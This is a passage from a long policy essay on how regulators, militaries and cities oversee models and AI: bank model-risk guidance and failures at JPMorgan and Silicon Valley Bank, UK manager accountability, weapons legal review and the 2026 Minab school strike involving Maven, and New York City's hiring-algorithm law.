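Many banks would buy the scoring model instead of building it. The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to purchased models, but it recognised that a vendor may refuse to reveal its code. The bank should ask for evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, what data the vendor trained it on, and where it works badly. If that data came from borrowers in other regions or with other kinds of job, the bank has to check whether the results apply to its own customers.

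The bank can still test a model it can't inspect. It can vary the inputs, compare the scores with another model's, and track defaults among its own borrowers. It also needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business or ends the contract. A small bank may manage without its own model builders, but someone there must understand the product well enough to know when it doesn't suit the bank.

If fifty banks buy the same scoring model, they may all misjudge self-employed borrowers in the same way. Each bank would see only its own losses. Federal bank supervisors can examine some technology vendors directly, which gives them a way to spot a shared fault. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2025 that the credit union regulator lacks this power.

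The rules on vendors are also changing. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### The April 2026 revision

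On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business that community banks normally don't.

The revision puts more weight on materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model affects the bank's business, for example the value of the loans it helps to approve. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models for managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements generally rank higher. The bank judges materiality itself. If it considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than track it and watch for changes that would make it material. The scoring model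 would probably be material at a bank with a large consumer loan business. But if the bank first tried it on a few small loans in the app, it could start with light checks and keep them for too long as lending grew.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) drops the call for annual reviews and bases the frequency of checks on the model. A bank should generally validate a model before using it, but can use it sooner if it has an urgent business need and takes precautions. The section on roles calls for clear accountability but doesn't mention the board of directors or model owners. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

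The new text states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows action when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that nobody validated the scoring model can therefore no longer just point to the guidance, but has to show that the bank broke a law or put itself at risk.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (software that takes actions with limited human involvement). The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The scoring model is neither generative nor an agent, so the guidance covers it. If the bank replaced it with an agent that read applicants' bank statements, asked them questions and approved loans, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the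 software would be making more of the decision.

### Reasons, objections and a request that has not appeared

The agencies justified the revision by citing fifteen years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They argued that a small bank with a few simple models shouldn't need the same checks as a large one. Some banks had wanted changes but were not very critical of the 2011 text. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had asked for clarification but called the old guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, including from AI.

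An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited large language models poorly but criticizes regulators for removing it without providing another. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and a bank may struggle to say where an error began or who should have caught it. The article also notes that the GAO had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labeled guidance. Calling the new text guidance may therefore not settle what examiners will expect. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise argues that banks remain responsible for these risks.

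Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has raised a similar concern. She called for an assessment of whether guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). She noted that the revised text covers only traditional models and basic uses of AI.

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Five federal agencies had issued a similar request on AI in finance in March 2021 (regreport.info, *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention*, 2021). The new request was still only planned on 9 July 2026 (CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

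By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators published its own examination questions and risk tiers, as Pape reported. The same month, state attorneys general asked Congress to do more about AI agents in finance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

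The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative AI and agents and has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing and recovery from failures. It suggests judging risk by the possible consequences and the system's autonomy, so a simple agent that can make payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

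An examiner could ask which applications the lending agent may approve, whether a person reviews each decision first, and how the bank would switch the agent off. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, so the bank doesn't have to adopt any particular answer. The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This fits Harker's view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

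The OCC produced the framework without new legislation, less than seven months after excluding these systems. But a bank supervised by another agency may face different questions about the same AI agent, and even a bank the OCC supervises can't be sure which weaknesses would lead to action.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

The record on modern AI is too short to show whether this kind of supervision works, but banks have had serious failures with older models. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Other traders called the man behind the positions the "London Whale" because his trades were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a detailed account in March 2013.

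The bank's Chief Investment Office, which held the positions, used a measure called value at risk, which estimates the loss that the bank should not exceed on 95 percent of days. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior managers knew about the existing model's warning. They raised the limit temporarily and approved a new model that cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million.

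The new figure left room for more trading. According to the Senate report, the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The office then breached other risk limits, and breaches from January to April totaled more than 330.

JPMorgan's validators did not provide effective challenge. The bank's investigation, published in 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The reviewers had noticed some weaknesses but approved the model before anyone fixed them, and the investigation found signs that pressure from the trading side had hurried the review. SR 11-7, then less than a year old, had warned about spreadsheets and about users who accept results that suit them.

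The OCC had received reports of the January breaches but did not follow them up. The Senate report found that the OCC learned how serious the trades were from newspaper articles in April. It then began asking questions but at first accepted the bank's assurances. On 10 May, JPMorgan announced losses of about $2 billion and returned to the old model. This raised the Chief Investment Office's reported average risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. US prosecutors charged two former employees over the reporting of the losses but dropped the case in 2017.

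### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank used a model to estimate how a change in rates would affect its overall value. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, reports that the bank had exceeded its limits on this measure on and off since 2017.

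In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank changed the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits for longer. This reduced the reported risk without changing the bank's assets. The review found little support for the assumption. The bank had grown too quickly to have useful history, and its customers were mostly technology companies that could withdraw large sums. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

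The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that supervisors had seen weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not formally require corrections until November 2022, when they judged its simulations unreliable. They planned to lower its rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. It then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review blamed the bank's managers and board first. It also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly and described a culture that pushed them to collect more evidence before acting.

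At both banks, a model showed that a limit had been breached, and managers responded by changing the model. A technical test of the new version might have exposed the flaw in JPMorgan's formula, but it would have been less useful at Silicon Valley Bank, whose mistake was an assumption about customers. The most revealing fact in each case was that the change followed a breach, which an examiner with access to the bank's risk reports was well placed to see. The supervisors had that access but failed to act in time.

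Both banks were far above the $30 billion threshold, so SR 26-2 would have been relevant to them. The guidance still recommends effective challenge, but an examiner who objected to the new deposit assumption today could not rely on it alone and would have to treat the assumption as an unsafe practice or a violation of law. Regulators have also set a higher standard for supervisory criticism in general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to reverse those policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

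### Whether supervisors have the skills

Model risk supervision needs fewer government experts than direct testing would, because banks pay for most of the technical work. The examiner of the scoring model can read the validators' report instead of repeating their tests. But someone at the agency has to be able to recognise a poor report, for example one that never mentions self-employed borrowers.

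In 2023 the GAO concluded that federal financial regulators could do more to support their staff's expertise in financial technology, a field that includes AI. In a 2025 report on AI in finance, it found that the model risk guidance of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, was too limited in scope and detail. The GAO recommended expanding it.

Staff numbers are also a concern. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank noted that the Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. In October 2025 the Fed announced plans to cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. These figures don't directly measure AI skills, but a shrinking staff makes it harder to add specialists. The OCC has acknowledged using AI to help prepare its November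 framework, which a person then reviewed and approved.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom also leaves AI in finance to existing regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI, because its existing ones already applied. The EU, by contrast, includes credit scoring among the high-risk uses in its AI Act.

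British rules differ from American ones mainly in how they assign personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024 for banks with approval to use their own capital models, also require each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management.

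This meets the test for responsibility better than the US guidance does, since a regulator can impose a stated consequence on a named person. In 2018 TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The case resembles that of the purchased scoring model, although it did not involve AI, and a single fine years after the event may not change much.

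AI could make such cases harder to decide. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services in January 2026, when more than three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. Firms had told the committee that managers find it hard to show they understood and controlled a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain. It is unclear whether a manager who relied on a competent validation report for the scoring model would have done enough.

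The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. It also called for stress tests that simulate an AI-related market shock. The Bank of England has since become more active on some of these risks. Anand and colleagues reported that in October it was pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption.

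The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate technology companies as critical suppliers to the financial system, which would let financial regulators oversee their services directly. The Treasury has had this power since January 2025, but it had not designated any AI or cloud companies when the committee reported a year later.

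## Armed forces: legal review of weapons and the chain of command

In the armed forces, the same ministry usually buys the AI, uses it and checks it, whereas bank supervisors examine companies they neither own nor run. Civilian rules rarely apply to military AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

Before a state adopts a new weapon, its lawyers should decide whether international law allows its use. In the United States, senior officials must also approve certain weapons that choose their own targets. During a war, military lawyers advise commanders on individual strikes.

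Suppose an army wants two AI products. One is a drone that circles over an area, recognises tanks with its camera and attacks them without asking an operator. The other is a decision-support system, which is software that informs a decision a person formally takes. It turns satellite images, intercepted messages and intelligence files into a list of buildings to attack. An officer approves each building, and a conventional missile destroys it. In the United States, the drone would face all three checks, but the software might face only the lawyer's advice on each strike.

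### Legal review of new weapons

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that reviewers should bar a weapon if its use would always be unlawful and set conditions if only some uses would be. If tests showed that a drone sometimes mistook tractors for tanks, reviewers might allow it only in places with no farms.

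The treaty lets each state decide who carries out the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or even a battlefield commander can do it. Reviewers don't need to be engineers, but they must understand a weapon's test results well enough to judge them. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field could do this for complex AI, because they may have no technical experts to consult.

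More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. The true number could be higher, since states don't have to publish their reviews. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the reviews are.

The United States has not joined the treaty. It has reviewed weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy, and it rejects the view that Article 36 binds countries outside the treaty. Israel takes a similar position. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that all states must review weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan partly agrees, but thinks this duty applies only immediately before a weapon enters service and covers fewer areas of law. The disagreement matters because the US Department of Defense can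 rewrite its policy without asking Congress or other countries.

### What AI changes about a review

Reviewers of a new rifle can expect later copies to behave like the one they examined. But the drone's developer may retrain its software within weeks if the enemy starts disguising its tanks. The new version might recognise disguised tanks but also mistake some buses for them. Article 36 has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, which set out permitted changes in advance. If a state repeated the whole review after every update, the update might arrive too late to be useful, but if it never did so, it would be relying on tests of software it no longer used.

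Reviewers also have trouble predicting what a system will do. Buchan notes that developers can't always explain why a neural network acts as it does, so reviewers have to rely heavily on testing. If testers show the drone 300 vehicles and it never attacks the wrong one, they can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. An army that used it 1,000 times might still attack up to ten wrong targets. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so a summer test wouldn't cover snow.

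The list software might escape review because the treaty doesn't define "weapon, means or method of warfare". On a narrow reading, the weapon is the missile, which lawyers approved years ago, and the software counts as office equipment. On a broader reading, software that helps determine what an army attacks is part of its method of warfare. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because an error in the list could kill as many people as an error in the drone. But a state that prefers the narrow reading can adopt the software without any lawyer checking how it handles a ten-year-old intelligence file.

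### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The United States issued its main policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The drone is therefore autonomous, and the missile that an officer aims at a building on the list is at most semi-autonomous.

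The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. For the drone, that judgement could be a commander's decision about where and when to launch it.

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The department's lawyers help review its legality. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

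Several kinds of weapon don't need this approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, if they target objects. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles would usually qualify. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt.

The drone's developers would have to show through realistic tests that it works as expected against an enemy who tries to fool it, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't keep to those limits, it should stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff should be able to audit the technology and the data behind it.

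The Department of Defense's rules cover later changes more fully than Article 36 does. The drone needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. The military services must also monitor weapons for changes that call for more testing. But these rules depend on somebody recognising that a change is substantial. Developers who don't know that the retrained drone mistakes buses for tanks may treat the new version as a routine update.

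The department has an office for AI, led by the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who issues guidance on testing and advises the secretary but does not approve weapons. This is a small combined design within one ministry, in which specialists supply expertise and the existing hierarchy makes the decisions. A separate office, led by the director of operational test and evaluation, judges whether major weapons have met testing standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

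In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. It excludes systems that are not weapons. The department doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often officials refuse approval or ask for changes.

### Legal advice on individual strikes

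Once the list software is in use, its suggestions enter the ordinary process for choosing targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that US doctrine divides this process into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. The software would matter most in target development, when staff must confirm that each proposed target is a lawful military objective and that the information about it is current. They are not supposed to accept a database label without checking it.

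Military lawyers, called judge advocates, review planned attacks at each level of command. They ask whether the target is military, whether the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and whether planners have taken all feasible precautions. The commander decides whether to attack.

A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval barracks with no civilians nearby will probably not object. If the building has since become a clinic, the lawyer will not learn that from the file. The lawyer could ask when someone last checked the file against a recent photograph, but may have little time to ask when hundreds of targets need review at once.

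### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but in March a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces at fault, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

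Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. Just Security counts at least 165 dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and the school gained its own entrances. It had brightly painted walls and a sports field, and had been active online for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly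 used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against recent images.

Bloomberg published a more detailed account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, though the headline goes further than the findings. One analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people planning the strike never saw the note. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes a delayed move from one of the agency's databases to another.

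In terms of the first test, somebody caught the failure seven years before it killed anyone, but nobody corrected it. A working link between the databases might have helped, but having more analysts look at more images would not have if their notes had gone into the same unconnected system.

The military may also have missed a chance to limit the harm during the attack. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, though other accounts mention two. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then struck. It is not publicly known whether anyone assessed the damage between strikes or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

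### What is known about the role of AI

US forces chose many of their targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that combines data. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven therefore resembles the list software much more than the drone. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

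In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the strike. According to another early report, in Just Security, officials thought it unlikely that the error had started with an AI tool. Bloomberg's September account gave AI a larger role. As Erfan relays it, staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some people at Central Command expected it to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning about the school.

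These reports don't necessarily conflict. The wrong label was a human mistake that had been in the database for years, and staff may have skipped a check because they believed Maven was doing it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a check was evidently feasible, but that doesn't prove Palantir had promised one or the Pentagon had asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features.

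No public account establishes whether Maven proposed the building as a target, how it ranked the building if it did, or what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen. Just Security suggests that the software may have made an old label look like a fresh analytical result. Such software could plausibly fail this way, but nobody has shown that it did here.

Speed probably contributed. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff must have prepared many of these targets earlier, so the average is not the time they had to consider each one. Still, according to the Bloomberg account, staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past wars. The rush could explain why nobody noticed the error in the final days, but the agency had had about nine years to correct the building's record.

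AI might also have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope AI will automatically compare target files with public services such as Google Maps, with people examining any mismatch. The Minab school would have been a good candidate for this check, since its new use was visible from above and online. But the check could give false reassurance about a school with no online presence.

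### Fewer specialists in civilian harm and law

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian casualties, and Congress then required it to maintain a centre of expertise on the subject. By the time of the strike, Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to this work. According to the Bloomberg account that Erfan summarises, the department's staff for it had fallen by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had worked on improving safeguards, told ProPublica that after the strike he couldn't help thinking about what might have gone differently.

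It is uncertain whether the lost staff would have found the school. Part of their job was to help commanders understand where civilians lived, studied and gathered, and the school was easy to recognise in a current image. But ten people couldn't have examined 1,000 targets by hand in a few days. They would have needed to start earlier or insist that planners compare every file with recent images. The cuts removed one opportunity to catch the error, but that doesn't establish that they caused the strike.

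Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and that September the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. No public report connects either decision with Minab. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the agency's old label would not have exposed the mistake, so a larger legal staff might have approved the same target. Independent lawyers could have helped earlier by demanding a limit on the age of target files.

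An army can keep much of its expertise through such changes because it has its own schools, career paths and written doctrine. The requirement to verify targets was still in the manuals in February 2026, but political leaders had removed the specialists most likely to ask whether anyone had followed it, much as new leaders at the FDA had dismissed recently hired AI reviewers.

### The report the Pentagon has not released

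The military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). In March it opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from planners to the crews who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Egypt Independent reported that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

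In May, the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Two months later, Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but they did not get them. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

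The Pentagon can use a finished report to correct its databases even if the report stays secret. But other armies can't learn from it, and neither Congress nor the families can check whether the corrections match the causes. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

The military may not always keep the records that such a check requires. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A spokesperson later told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for transparent and auditable methods and data sources. If investigators can't establish which strikes involved AI, they can't compare the errors in those strikes with the errors in others.

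The evidence on the wider effect of such tools is weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after US forces introduced AI into targeting there. However, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the rules.

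### When a commander is responsible

Armies assign responsibility more explicitly than hospitals or software companies do. Every soldier has a superior, and under the doctrine of command responsibility a superior can be guilty of crimes that others committed. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the perpetrators, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A captain who hears that his soldiers are shooting prisoners and does nothing can go to prison.

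The doctrine requires an underlying crime, which is difficult to establish after a mistake. An attack on a school violates the law of armed conflict if planners failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed that failure. The United States considers an attack lawful if the attackers held a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. Even under that standard, someone would have to explain why it was reasonable to trust such an old label.

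A violation is not necessarily a war crime. Just Security argues that prosecutors at an international court would have to prove that someone intended to attack a civilian building, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that it was a school. It also doubts that command responsibility would apply unless somebody had specifically warned the commanders. This reading of the knowledge requirement seems too strict, because the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, uses a "should have known" standard for military commanders. But that standard concerns knowledge of subordinates' crimes, so it doesn't help a prosecutor who can't prove that a subordinate committed one. The United States also has not joined the Rome Statute.

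Dereliction of duty, under US military law, is a more realistic charge. A service member commits it by negligently failing to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone meant to hit a school. Just Security considers this the best route to individual accountability, if investigators can tie the failure to update or verify the record to a particular person.

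### The argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

Some philosophers and lawyers think autonomous weapons would make these problems impossible to solve. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow started from the principle that war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then asked who could be to blame if a weapon that learns from experience did something that would be a war crime for a soldier.

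The programmers might be to blame if they were negligent. But if they had warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target, Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame them for a choice they couldn't predict or control. The commander gave the order to deploy the weapon, but the more autonomous it is, the less that order determines what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who also act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility.

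Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the legal version of this argument in "Mind the Gap" (2015). A machine has no criminal intent, so it can't commit the underlying crime that command responsibility requires. A commander might also be unable to foresee what the machine would do, and couldn't punish it afterwards. Victims who sued would face the legal immunity of the military and its contractors. The two groups wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

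One reply, made by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt in 2013, is that a person can be held responsible for the decision to use a weapon. If a commander sends the tank-hunting drone over a town after testers have warned that it confuses buses with tanks, the commander has taken a reckless risk, even if nobody could predict which bus it would hit. Directive 3000.09 takes the same approach by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

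This reply works best when somebody knew about the danger. If the drone had passed every test and then attacked a bus for a reason nobody had foreseen, the commander might have behaved reasonably throughout. Sparrow would say that nobody is responsible for the deaths. A defender of the weapon could answer that war already includes such deaths, for example when a well-maintained missile suffers a rare mechanical fault. The two sides would then disagree about whether the drone's choice of a target is more like a mechanical fault or a soldier's decision.

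Another reply is to hold the state responsible rather than individuals. Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them. A claimant usually doesn't have to prove that any officer intended harm, so the state can be liable for what the drone does even if no person is guilty of a crime.

### Applying these arguments to Minab

People approved the Minab target and Maven did not fire the missiles, so the case differs from those Sparrow described. In principle, each of those people can be asked why they approved it, but most could blame somebody else. The planners relied on the intelligence agency's label, and the lawyers reviewed a file that contained it. Some staff trusted Maven to flag bad data, but Palantir says this was not its job. A person was in charge of the final decision, yet responsibility was still dispersed in the way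 that critics of autonomous weapons fear.

This can happen without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. The first killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the second killed ten civilians, including seven children, in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 strike but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody over the 2021 strike.

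Individuals therefore remain liable in law, but that liability has produced few consequences. A charge of dereliction might succeed against an analyst or officer who ignored a clear instruction to verify the building. It would probably fail if local procedures allowed staff to rely on the database. In that case the fault would lie with whoever set the procedures, the pace of the campaign and the size of the civilian harm team. Some of those decisions belonged to civilian leaders such as Hegseth, who cannot be charged with dereliction because the offence applies only to people in uniform.

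The case for holding the state responsible is stronger, because it doesn't depend on identifying one guilty person when many were careless. But someone has to enforce that responsibility. Airwars noted that as of June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians at the school. American law generally bars claims against the government over combat in wartime and over injuries suffered abroad, so the families have little prospect of compensation through US courts.

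That leaves Congress, which can question officials and control the Pentagon's money. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation report, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The measure would have penalised him for withholding the report, not for anything that led to the strike.

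## New York City: a hiring-algorithm law given to a consumer agency

Unlike the FDA, bank supervisors and military commanders, who knew their fields long before AI arrived, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was new to the field when the city made it responsible for a law on hiring algorithms. The department licenses businesses and enforces rules on matters such as misleading prices, paid leave and delivery workers' pay. It had no specialists in AI or discrimination.

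The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless they have arranged a bias audit and given certain notices.

Suppose a retailer uses software that reads applications for sales jobs and sorts them into "interview" and "reject". The software learned from the retailer's past hires, few of whom lived in certain zip codes, so it tends to reject people who live there, many of whom are Black. Neither the retailer nor the applicants know about this pattern.

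### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

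The law covers hiring software if a retailer's recruiters interview everyone the software selects and nobody else. Software is exempt if recruiters give its recommendation the same weight as a reference and a short phone call, even if their decisions nearly always match the recommendation. The retailer decides for itself which description fits, and it doesn't have to register the tool or explain to anyone why it considers the tool exempt.

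### The bias audit

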